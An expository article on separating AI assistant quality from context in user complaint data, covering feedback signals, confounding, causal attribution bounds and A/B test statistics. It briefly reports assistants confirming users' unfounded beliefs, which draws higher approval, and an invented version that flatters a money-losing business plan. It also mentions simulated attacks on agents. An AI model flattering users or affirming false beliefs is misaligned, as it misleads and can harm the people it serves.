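# Separating system quality from context in user feedback on AI assistants

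## What a user complaint measures

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are products built around a language model, and the companies that run them collect feedback from users. Some users click a thumbs-down button under an answer, some write a report, and many just type an irritated follow-up message. Companies watch this feedback because it arrives every day, costs almost nothing and comes from real use instead of a test set. When complaints rise, somebody at the company has to work out whether the assistant got worse.

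Take an invented assistant that ran on version A in March and on version B in April.

| Month (invented figures) | Version | Conversations | Complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | A | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| April | B | 100,000 | 3,150 | 3.15% |

A complaint here means any recorded sign that a user was dissatisfied with a response: a thumbs-down, a written report, or a follow-up message that a reviewer or a program classifies as dissatisfied. The complaint rate is the number of complaints divided by the number of conversations in which a user could have complained. It rose by 1.15 percentage points, more than half its starting value.

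Version B may well be worse, but the same figures could appear if users brought harder tasks in April, if a rival's product raised their standards, or if a designer made the thumbs-down button bigger. Investigators therefore separate the system (the model together with its prompts, tools, settings and serving infrastructure) from the context, which is everything outside the system that affects a complaint. The thumbs-down button is part of the context under this definition, even though the company controls it.

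### From a task to a recorded complaint

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to chart her company's quarterly sales, and it leaves the vertical axis unlabelled. She had assumed there would be labels, so the chart disappoints her. She can click thumbs-down, type a request for labels, or add them herself in ten seconds and say nothing. If she says nothing, the assistant provider's log looks the same as it would if she had been delighted.

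A complaint reaches the log only if a user brings a task, the system answers, the user finds the answer worse than expected, and the user decides to report it. Any of these can change from one month to the next while the others stay the same.

Some kinds of request satisfy users more often than others. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, distinguishes "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, from "Doing" messages, which request a finished piece of work. In a passage that National Review quotes, the paper reports that Asking messages consistently rate higher, both in direct user feedback and according to a classifier that estimates satisfaction. Satisfaction scores would therefore probably fall in a month with more Doing messages, even if the model hadn't changed, so a comparison between months needs to account for differences in the mix of tasks.

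The answer depends on the model and the rest of the system around it. Engineers can rewrite the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, a search tool can fail, or an overloaded server can cut an answer short. Answers also vary by chance because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a labelled chart one day and an unlabelled one the next.

The user's expectation is harder to observe, because people seldom state it until an answer misses it. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted expectations from users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. From 4.8 million exchanges it kept 12,000, with an average of 2.9 expectations each. Many of these concerned practical usefulness and compliance with instructions. GPT-4o, the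 best of the six models tested, scored only 2.72 out of 5 at meeting them. The test is harsh, because every item was built from something a user had failed to get from a first answer, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The score may therefore not carry over to other models, but their correct answers can still disappoint users.

Expectations differ between people and change over time. *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (Martinez Montes and Khojah, 2025) surveyed 62 software engineers. One respondent said that knowing how language models work keeps expectations low, so a failure on a difficult task hurts less. Others blamed themselves for writing a bad prompt, and an engineer who blames herself has little reason to click thumbs-down. Rising expectations lead to more complaints, because an answer that pleased people in March can annoy them in April.

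Dissatisfaction is also distinct from error. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, point out that a developer can be frustrated by a correct answer she does not understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. *WildReward* (2026) describes a related problem, in which users complain after the assistant rightly refuses a sensitive request.

Then comes the decision to report. When Martinez Montes and Khojah asked what engineers do after an unexpected answer, 41 of the 62 said they change the prompt and try again. Twelve said they give the model feedback, and two do nothing. The chance that a dissatisfied user records the dissatisfaction is the reporting probability, and it enters the complaint rate as a multiplier:

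$$\text{complaint rate} \approx P(\text{dissatisfied}) \times P(\text{reports} \mid \text{dissatisfied})$$

The relation is approximate because satisfied users sometimes hit the wrong button and programs sometimes misread a message. The company sees the left-hand side but neither factor on the right.

### The forms feedback takes

A thumbs-down is the least ambiguous signal, but it is very rare. Nam and colleagues studied about 6,300 conversations between 372 developers and a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in 2025. The developers rated roughly 200 answers, or 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. A thumbs-down also doesn't include a reason, so a missing axis label and a server failure leave identical records.

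A thumbs-up is also weak evidence of quality. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the potential to disempower the user, such as those where the assistant confirms a user's unfounded belief that relatives are spying on them. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A company could therefore have no complaints and still be harming its users.

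Written reports can supply the missing reason, but they take more effort from the user. Even then, the user describes a symptom. "The code stopped halfway" could mean that the model ended its response early, that a length limit in the settings cut it off, or that the connection dropped, and the user usually can't tell which.

Follow-up messages are far more plentiful than thumbs ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a scheme with four kinds of negative follow-up: the user rephrases the request, says the answer was wrong, says it was wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something the answer left out. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of developers' messages. They found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of interactions, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. About 7% of messages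 were negative and 1% positive.

This richer data is still incomplete, because a third of the Google conversations consisted of a single user message and had no follow-up to score. Developers also paste error messages into the chat, and the program often misclassified these as anger until the team added a step to set the pasted text aside. The program's labels matched those that two of the researchers assigned by hand for 75% of messages overall and 85% of negative messages.

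The bigger problem is deciding what counts as a complaint. *WildReward* used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat and classed 17% as negative and 82% as neutral. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages (88%), with praise rare throughout. Their sample is tiny, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Liu and colleagues treat a request to label the y-axis of a plot, much like the analyst's, as a sign that the first answer fell short, while *WildReward* classes follow-up questions as neutral.

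Automatic detection adds its own error. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in their hand-labelled conversations, it caught 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. If a company switches to a different detector between March and April, the amount of feedback it measures can change even if users give the same feedback in both months.

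Finally, users can leave without commenting. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up 1.25% of user messages, and attributes the low figure to users ending conversations once they are satisfied. Frustrated users end conversations too. The labelling instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which concerns a small model that learns from users' reactions, class silence, sarcasm, settling for a result and moving on without comment as unclear. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to define abandonment as a complaint, although the count will then miss users who give up in disgust.

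### Why people give so little feedback

For *Feedback by Design*, a 2026 paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Nikhil Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 users for half an hour each. Eleven regularly used assistants for demanding work such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly wanted things like medical help and clothing recommendations.

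Half of the sixteen participants said that when a conversation goes wrong, they repeat or rephrase the request, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Others restart the chat, try a rival assistant, or accept a mediocre answer and fix it by hand. Four of the five inexperienced users had not known they could give feedback.

The researchers sorted the obstacles into four barriers, using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. The common ground barrier arises when the assistant loses track of the goal and the user quits instead of correcting it. The verifiability barrier arises because checking an answer takes work, so people settle for a "gut check", and an error that nobody notices produces no complaint. The communication barrier arises when the user can tell that something is off but cannot put it into words. The informativeness barrier arises when the user types "try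 again" and leaves the assistant to guess.

These obstacles depend partly on the system and partly on how people use it. Ten of the sixteen interviewees named loss of context as a breakdown, and several tied it to long sessions, so a month of longer sessions could bring more complaints about an unchanged model. A bad assistant can also reduce complaints by discouraging people from using it. One interviewee said they would probably stop trying a task after learning that it takes seven prompts to get right. They would then file no more complaints about that task, which would lower the complaint rate.

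In a second study, the team built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with aids such as comments pinned to a particular passage. Twenty people did one writing task in it and another in ordinary ChatGPT, in random order. Their feedback messages averaged 585 characters in FeedbackGPT and 242 in ChatGPT, and 91% of the FeedbackGPT messages gave specific, usable instructions, compared with 66% in ChatGPT. Yet participants rated the output almost identically, at 3.91 and 3.87 out of 5, and the researchers detected no significant difference in how often the model failed. The sample is too small to make the exact figures reliable, and the study did not measure how many people complained. Still, it is decent evidence that an interface can change the feedback users write without changing their satisfaction.

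### Confounding, chance and selection

Confounding occurs when something else changes along with the thing under study and also affects the outcome. Suppose that students complain in 4% of their conversations and everyone else in 1%, regardless of the version. A new version ships in the week that term begins, and the share of conversations that come from students rises from 10% to 40%. The complaint rate then rises from 1.3% to 2.2% entirely because of the larger share of students.

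Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide whether each user gets the old version or the new one. Students then land in both groups in about equal proportion, as does every other kind of user, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. In the March and April example, by contrast, everyone in March got version A and everyone in April got version B, so anything else that changed between the months could also explain a difference in complaints.

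A confidence interval expresses how far a figure might be off through chance alone. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. For a complaint rate $p$ measured over $n$ conversations, it is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 20 of 1,000 conversations draw complaints, the rate is 2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%. March's 2,000 complaints in 100,000 conversations give the same rate with a narrower interval, 1.91% to 2.09%. April's interval is 3.04% to 3.26%. The formula treats conversations as independent, but one angry user can have thirty of them, so accurate intervals would be somewhat wider. Even so, the gap between the two months is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could easily be due to confounding, which collecting more data in the same way would not fix.

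Selection occurs when recorded cases differ from unrecorded ones. Suppose 50 novices and 50 experts are equally dissatisfied, but 2% of the novices and 20% of the experts report it. The company receives one complaint from a novice and ten from experts, and may conclude that its assistant is failing experts. A change in the reporting rate can also create a false trend. If 10,000 users were dissatisfied each month, and 20% of them complained in March and 31.5% in April, the result would be the 2,000 and 3,150 complaints in the table.

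The ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up on a real dashboard can be consistent with a wide range of answer quality. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) considers a dashboard with two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up. Users who got a bad answer might be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.7 times as likely to click as users who got a good one. By the paper's formula, the share of good answers could therefore be anywhere from about 31% to 70%.

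Investigators can choose among several types of methods, depending on what they want to learn. A randomised comparison tests whether one version draws more complaints than another from the same kinds of users over the same period. Adjusting for task mix shows how much of a rise in complaints remains once the analyst holds the tasks constant. A frozen reference model, which engineers leave unchanged while people keep judging it, can show whether users' standards have moved. Off-policy evaluation uses existing logs to estimate how a different model would have fared. In replay, that model responds to the logged conversations and someone judges its new answers. Expert re-review establishes what went wrong in a sampled conversation. Automated classification, with a statistical correction for the classifier's mistakes, estimates how many complaints each cause accounts for.

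## What it means for the model to cause a complaint

Suppose version B drew the analyst's chart without axis labels, and she clicked thumbs-down. Whether version B caused the complaint depends on whether she would also have clicked thumbs-down if version A had handled the same request at the same moment. Statisticians call her responses under the two versions potential outcomes. Holland (1986) explains the idea in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and credits Rubin (1974) with applying it to causation in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*.

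For a conversation $u$, let $Y_A(u)$ equal 1 if the user would complain under version A and 0 if not, and define $Y_B(u)$ the same way for version B. The effect of B relative to A on that conversation is

$$Y_B(u) - Y_A(u)$$

A value of 1 means that version B causes a complaint, and −1 means that it prevents one. A value of 0 means that the choice of version makes no difference, because the user would either complain about both or be happy with both.

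The company sees only one of the two values, because only one version answered. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't spend the same year on the old one. Flicking a light switch up and down shows both outcomes only if we assume nothing else in the room changes between flicks. The analyst is more like the pupil, because if the company sent her version A's chart the next day, she would judge it after seeing a bad chart and perhaps fixing it herself. Engineers can replay her request on version A, but they still wouldn't know how she would have reacted to the chart.

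### Naming the alternative

Holland also points out that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. If version A leaves out axis labels too, version B did not cause the analyst's complaint relative to A. Version B may still have caused the complaint relative to a rival assistant that labels its charts. "The model caused the complaint" therefore has a definite meaning only if we specify what would have answered instead.

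The attributable share is the proportion of complaints that would not have occurred under a stated alternative system, and it depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. Suppose someone could check 100 complaints about version B and found that 30 would not have occurred under version A, 15 would not have occurred under a rival product, and 85 would not have occurred if every answer had been flawless. The attributable share would then be 30%, 15% or 85%. A company deciding whether to roll back to version A needs the 30% figure. The 85% figure is the most that better answers could prevent, and no engineer can deploy a system that always answers flawlessly.

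Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, raises the same objection in public health, where researchers had published conflicting estimates of the share of deaths due to obesity. She argues that better data and statistical models can't fix the problem, because the share has a clear meaning only for a specific intervention with specific consequences.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

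In a separate invented case, the company randomly assigns 10,000 conversations to each of the two versions. Users complain in 200 conversations under version A and 300 under version B, so the complaint rates are $r_A = 2\%$ and $r_B = 3\%$.

The average effect of version B on the complaint rate is $r_B - r_A$, or one percentage point. Random assignment makes this easy to estimate because, apart from chance, each group's complaint rate is what the other group's would have been with the other version.

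The attributable share asks how many of the 300 complaints under version B would have disappeared under version A. The usual calculation is

$$\frac{r_B - r_A}{r_B} = \frac{3\% - 2\%}{3\%} = \frac{1}{3}$$

but this is a net figure. If version B also prevented some complaints that version A would have drawn, then more than 100 of the 300 are new, and the true share is higher than a third.

The probability of necessity, or PN, concerns a particular complaint. It is the probability that the user would not have complained under version A, given that version B answered and she did complain:

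$$PN = P(Y_A = 0 \mid \text{version B answered, user complained})$$

If the investigator knows nothing else about the complaint, PN equals the attributable share. Details about the complaint can raise or lower it. For example, if version B is much worse at charts but slightly better at poems, PN for a complaint about a chart is higher than the overall share.

The attributable share also misses changes in timing. Suppose version B annoys a user at the third message, and version A would have annoyed the same user at the tenth. The conversation draws a complaint either way, so it doesn't enter the attributable share, even though version B caused the annoyance to come sooner. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, illustrate this with 24 leukaemia cases among soldiers exposed to radiation, 18 of which would have occurred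 without it. The radiation might have produced six new cases and had no effect on the others. It might instead have brought every case forward by five years, moving six of them into the study period. The excess is 25% in both scenarios, and counting more cases can't show which one happened. But the radiation contributed to a quarter of the cases in the first scenario and to all of them in the second.

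### Bounds on the probability of necessity

No experiment reveals PN directly, because it involves both potential outcomes of the same conversation. An experiment can still rule some values out. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, derive the limits. With random assignment, they are

$$\frac{\max(0,\; r_B - r_A)}{r_B} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(r_B,\; 1 - r_A)}{r_B}$$

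If the complaint rate is 3%, against 2% for version A, the lower bound is the difference of 1% divided by 3%, or one third. The upper bound is the smaller of 3% and 98%, divided by 3%, which is 1. So the chance that version A would have avoided a given complaint is between 33% and 100%.

The range is wide because the experiment doesn't show how much the two sets of complaints overlap. All three columns below match the observed rates exactly.

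| Conversations, out of 10,000, in which the user would complain (invented figures) | Full overlap | Half overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under both versions | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Under B only | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Under A only | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Under neither | 9,700 | 9,600 | 9,500 |
| Share of B's complaints that A would avoid | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires a different kind of data or more assumptions. Running the same experiment on ten million conversations would measure the 3% and 2% complaint rates more precisely, but it would not narrow the range between one third and 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when the two complaint rates add up to more than 100%, so it is useless for any normal assistant.

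The lower bound is more helpful. Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility, and Tian and Pearl show that this rule is conservative, because PN must exceed one half if the rate more than doubles. Here the rate rose by a factor of 1.5, so the experiment alone can't establish that a given complaint was more likely than not due to version B.

The lower bound is the exact answer if version B never prevents a complaint that version A would have drawn, so that the "under A only" row is empty. This assumption, called monotonicity, is plausible if version B is just version A on an overloaded server that cuts some answers short. It is much less plausible for two different models, since a new model usually fixes some of the old one's failures and introduces new ones.

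A breakdown by task can show that monotonicity is false. Suppose half the conversations in the invented experiment concern code, where complaints rise from 2% to 5%, and half concern writing, where they fall from 2% to 1%. The overall rates are still 2% and 3%. But version B has 250 coding complaints per 10,000 conversations, and at least 150 of them would not have occurred under A. The lower bound for all 300 complaints therefore rises from a third to a half. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) makes the general point that even incomplete knowledge of the causes can tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds.

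Chance also violates monotonicity, even between two copies of the same system. Suppose each copy draws complaints in 2% of conversations, only because of random differences in wording. Swapping one copy for the other would leave the average complaint rate unchanged, but 98% of the original complaints would disappear because the other copy's complaints would mostly occur in different conversations.

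An investigator can hold the randomness fixed for a single model by saving the state of its random number generator and reusing it after changing part of the text, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. They also point out that different ways of modelling the random choice can match on every word's probability but differ on what the model would have written. What version A would have said to the analyst therefore depends partly on how the investigator models that choice.

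A milder assumption than monotonicity is that conversations that go badly under one version tend to go badly under the other. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) finds that this assumption can substantially narrow the bounds for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. But for complaints as rare as these, it lowers the upper bound only from 100% to 98%.

Data on what people choose for themselves can reveal far more about PN. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug, using numbers they admit are contrived. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 without it, so by the usual calculation it caused an eighth of the deaths among users. Outside the trial, half of 2,000 patients choose the drug, and 2 users and 28 non-users die. The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had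 taken the drug. The non-users account for all 28, so neither of the users who died would have died without the drug, and PN is 1. An assistant that lets users pick a model from a menu produces this kind of data, which a company could combine with an experiment.

### When causes interact

Companies often want a breakdown of complaints by cause, but in general complaints can't be divided into percentages that add up to 100%, such as one for the model and another for hard tasks.

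*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses hypothetical cancer rates to show why the shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. People who smoke and drink get 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. They would get 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of their cases and alcohol for 67%, which adds up to 142%. Some cases need both causes, so removing either one would prevent them, and the calculation counts them twice.

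Suppose an assistant has a weaker and a stronger model. Users complain about 1% of the stronger model's answers, whether the task is easy or hard. They complain about 1% of the weaker model's answers to easy tasks and 10% of its answers to hard ones. On 1,000 hard tasks, the weaker model gets 100 complaints. Switching to the stronger model would leave 10, and so would switching to easy tasks. Assuming that neither switch creates new complaints, 90% of the complaints are attributable to the model and 90% to the difficulty of the tasks.

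The share of complaints due to hard tasks limits the share due to the model only if each complaint has a single cause. A manager who hears the figure for hard tasks might overlook this and conclude that the model is responsible for 10% at most. Rothman and Greenland describe scientists making the same mistake in a dispute over the share of cancer due to workplace exposures. The scientists added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that little was left for occupation.

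The shares also depend on how common the other causes are, even if the model's weakness stays the same. In a month when 10% of requests are hard, the weaker model's overall complaint rate is 1.9%, and replacing it would remove 47% of complaints. In a month when 40% are hard, the rate is 4.6%, and replacing the model would remove 78% of complaints.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* forces the shares to total 100% by giving weights to combinations of causes, so that "weak model and hard task together" would get its own share. That seems much better than recording one cause per complaint. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticises the equivalent practice in global health statistics because it falsely implies that the causes are independent and that removing one would cut the total by exactly its listed amount.

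### Cause and fault

A model can cause a complaint without making an error. Suppose a user asks version B whether her business plan would be profitable. It correctly answers that she would lose money on every sale, and she clicks thumbs-down. Version A would have praised the plan and she would have left happy, so version B caused the complaint relative to version A. The justified refusals that annoy users in *WildReward* can cause complaints in the same way.

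A model can also be at fault without causing a complaint. If versions A and B give a user the same wrong tax rate, and he would complain about either, version B is at fault but did not cause the complaint relative to version A. Expert reviewers who look for errors therefore measure something different from an experiment that compares complaint rates, so their percentages need not agree.

Causal analysis doesn't determine who should take responsibility either. Greenland and Robins consider lung cancers that needed both asbestos and smoking. Each exposure accounts for 100% of those cases, and they call how to divide compensation between the responsible parties a legal problem, not a scientific one. When they wrote, courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full. A company may well have good reason to make its model team deal with failures on hard tasks, but that decision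 likewise doesn't follow from the attributable share.

### The model and the rest of the system

In everyday use, "the model" often means the whole product. If a server cuts off an answer and the user complains, the system caused the complaint, in the sense that a working server would have prevented it, but the language model did not. To attribute a complaint to the model itself, an investigator has to compare that model with another while keeping the prompts, tools, settings and servers the same.

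Suppose version B in the randomised experiment combined a new model with a new prompt that asks for brief answers. The old model mostly ignored such requests, while the new one obeys and drops axis labels. Testing all four combinations might give these complaint rates:

| Invented figures | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 2% |
| New model | 2% | 3% |

Restoring either the old model or the old prompt removes the whole increase, so each is fully responsible for it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which studies AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, handles interacting steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each component adds over every order in which the components could be added. Here that would assign half a percentage point to the model and half to the prompt. These shares add up to the full increase, but the even split is an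 accounting convention, since undoing either change would remove all of the increase rather than half.

Software that diagnoses failures often attributes each one to a single cause. *Co-Harness* (2026) instructs a language model to read the record of an agent's failed run and choose one root cause from a list that includes an ambiguous prompt, a faulty tool definition, a memory overflow and an error by the agent itself. For the missing axis labels, either "ambiguous prompt" or "agent error" would be defensible.

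Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a saved point, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue. In one of their examples, a set of simulated attacks on agents, about 85% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. About 85% of the test tasks they could classify also delivered the attack that way, so the data could not show that attacks arriving through these responses were more or less dangerous than others.

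The problem of naming the alternative also arises when an investigator reruns an agent. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacement steps leads to success. The more replacements an investigator tries, the more steps will qualify, some of them by chance. If a rerun succeeds by chance 10% of the time, ten attempts give an irrelevant step a 65% chance of being counted as responsible.

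## Randomised comparisons of complaint rates

Measuring the average effect of version B on the complaint rate is much easier than finding the cause of any single complaint. The company runs both versions at the same time, randomly assigns each user to one, and compares the complaint rates. Software companies call this an A/B test and each group an arm. The arithmetic is simple, and most wrong answers come from how the test is designed.

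### Users, conversations or messages

The company can assign versions to users, to conversations or to single messages. Assigning by message produces the most data, but later answers in a conversation depend on earlier ones. If version A gives an analyst a chart with an unlabelled axis and version B then fails to fix it, her complaint could be about either version. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, a guide based on Microsoft's testing platform, point out that the unit of assignment can't be smaller than the unit of analysis. A company that measures complaints per conversation therefore can't assign versions by message, because a conversation containing both versions would fit in neither arm.

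Randomly assigning whole conversations to version A or B keeps the version the same throughout each conversation. The same people also use both versions, so differences between users mostly cancel out. The drawback is carry-over, where using one version affects how a user judges the other. For example, a user who got a labelled chart from version A in the morning may judge version B's unlabelled chart more harshly in the afternoon.

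Assigning each user to one version avoids most carry-over and lets the company see how habits change over several weeks, so it is usually the better choice for a new model. However, it leaves fewer independent units and doesn't fully separate the arms, because people with two accounts can end up in both and colleagues discuss their experiences. When an employer insists that all its staff use the same version, the company has to assign the whole organisation.

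Users shouldn't know which version they have. A label saying "new and improved" could raise their expectations or make them more forgiving, and the experiment would then measure the label's effect as well as the model's. Both versions need the same interface, including the thumbs-down button. If the new version runs on less busy servers, the experiment also compares server speed. Hiding the version never works perfectly, because regular users recognise a model by its tone. People who classify follow-up messages can at least work without knowing which version the user had.

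### What random assignment balances

Because chance decides the arms, both start with about the same mix of users, tasks and expectations. In terms of the potential outcomes $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ from the previous section,

$$E[Y_B \mid \text{assigned to B}] - E[Y_A \mid \text{assigned to A}] = E[Y_B - Y_A]$$

The left side is what the company can observe, and the right side is the average effect it wants.

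Outside events don't distort the comparison, because both arms run over the same days. If a rival releases a better assistant halfway through the experiment and users become fussier, complaints rise in both arms and the comparison stays fair, unlike the company's comparison of March with April. A redesigned thumbs-down button doesn't distort the comparison either if it reaches both arms at once, whereas overlapping product changes complicated an investigation at Anthropic.

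Randomisation balances the two arms only approximately. If a quarter of users are students and each arm has 2,000 users, the shares of students will differ by more than 2.7 percentage points about one time in 20. The confidence interval allows for this chance imbalance, but not for a later change in the population. If version B is worse only at essays, an experiment in exam season will show a larger effect than one in August, when fewer users are writing essays.

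Random assignment also doesn't keep the arms alike once people start using the product. If version B writes poor essays, students may take their essay tasks elsewhere, leaving its arm with easier tasks and fewer complaints. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, suggests how much a version can change usage. Meta assigned users at random, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm, and measured the results over a week. One version raised "engagement depth" by 18.2% over its predecessor, and the next lowered it by 2.9%. This metric averages usage only over people who used the chatbot, so the kinds of people counted may also differ between arms.

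The rate of complaints per conversation has a similar weakness, since each version can affect the number of conversations. The rate per assigned user has a fixed denominator, but it falls if people use the assistant less. It makes sense to report both rates, along with the number of active users in each arm, and to count everyone in the arm they started in, even if they leave.

A version can also change the probability that a dissatisfied user complains. Suppose version A leaves 10% of users dissatisfied and 20% of them complain, for a complaint rate of 2%. Version B leaves 8% dissatisfied, but it ends each answer by asking whether it helped, and 30% of the dissatisfied users complain, for a complaint rate of 2.4%. The experiment correctly finds that version B causes more complaints, even though it causes less dissatisfaction. To compare dissatisfaction, the company would need a model of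 reporting or a short survey of randomly chosen users in both arms.

### How many conversations to collect

Before starting the experiment, the company should write down what counts as a complaint, which detector will find it, what the denominator is and when the experiment will end. A company that compares 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the versions are identical.

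It also needs to decide the smallest difference worth detecting. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For complaint rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of independent conversations required in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_B - p_A)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $1-\beta$ is the power. At the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. To detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the company needs

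$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0215)}{0.002^2} \approx 81{,}000$$

Detecting a rise in the complaint rate from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 conversations in each arm. Halving the difference roughly quadruples that number, so small changes in a rare event take many conversations to detect.

Like the simple confidence interval, this formula assumes independent conversations. A tenth conversation with the same person adds less information than a first conversation with someone new. If every user has $m$ conversations, Deng, Knoblich and Lu give the factor by which the variance grows as

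$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if one person's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different people, and 1 if each person complains either every time or never. The required number of conversations grows by the same factor.

| Conversations per user (invented figures) | Correlation $\rho$ | Factor | Conversations per arm | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 81,000 | 81,000 |
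| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 117,000 | 11,700 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 226,000 | 22,600 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 278,000 | 5,600 |

A company can estimate $\rho$ from old logs. Real users also differ in how much they use the assistant, which usually makes the estimate even noisier.

### Checking the arms and estimating the difference

When the experiment ends, the company should check that the arms have the planned sizes before it looks at complaints. Suppose it planned an even split and finds 10,000 users in arm A and 9,500 in arm B. For an even split, the test statistic is the gap divided by the square root of the total:

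$$\frac{10{,}000 - 9{,}500}{\sqrt{19{,}500}} \approx 3.6$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 10,000, so something has probably gone wrong. For instance, version B might crash on older phones before the log records the user. The missing users would then be those with the worst experience, and the complaint rate in arm B would look too low. Finding the fault and rerunning the experiment is better than analysing the remaining data. The check has to count users rather than conversations, because the version can change the number of conversations without any fault in the experiment.

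*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an A/B test of a customer-support assistant with 1,328 users in the control arm and 1,346 in the other. If the plan was to split users evenly, chance easily explains the difference.

The estimated effect is the difference between the two complaint rates, but its standard error needs care. The previous section's invented experiment assigned 10,000 conversations to each version, with 200 complaints about version A and 300 about version B. Suppose the company instead assigns 2,000 users to each version and gets the same totals. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) would call complaints per conversation a ratio metric here, because the unit of analysis (a conversation) is smaller than the unit of assignment (a user). *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) treats such a metric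 as one per-user average divided by another, in this case complaints per user divided by conversations per user.

The delta method approximates the variance of a ratio by treating it as a straight line near its average. If user $i$ has $N_i$ conversations and $S_i$ complaints, and $r$ is the complaint rate in the arm, its standard error is approximately

$$SE(r) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - rN_i)^2}}{\sum_i N_i}$$

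Each term compares a user's complaints with the number expected from someone with that many conversations. For version A, with $r = 2\%$, the calculation might look like this:

| Users (invented figures) | Conversations each | Complaints each | $S_i - rN_i$ | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | 2 | 0 | −0.04 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 55.3 |
| 420 | 14 | 0 | −0.28 | 32.9 |
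| 50 | 14 | 1 | 0.72 | 25.9 |
| 30 | 14 | 3 | 2.72 | 222.0 |

The sum is 338.4. Dividing its square root by the 10,000 conversations gives a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.14 if the conversations were treated as independent. Two thirds of the sum comes from thirty people who each made three complaints.

If version B has a similar pattern, its standard error is about 0.22 points. The two arms are independent, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.18^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 0.29$. The effect is 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6. The relative increase is 50%, with a delta-method interval of roughly 15% to 85%. The attributable share of one third could then be anywhere from about 13% to 46%, without accounting for the complaints that version B prevented.

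Treating repeated observations as independent can make the standard error much too small. Deng, Knoblich and Lu simulated 1,000 clusters, which stand for users here, with averages of between 2 and 30 observations each. The naive standard error averaged 0.0052, but the true value was 0.0090. A nominal 95% interval based on the naive figure would contain the truth only about 75% of the time. The delta method gave a standard error of 0.0091.

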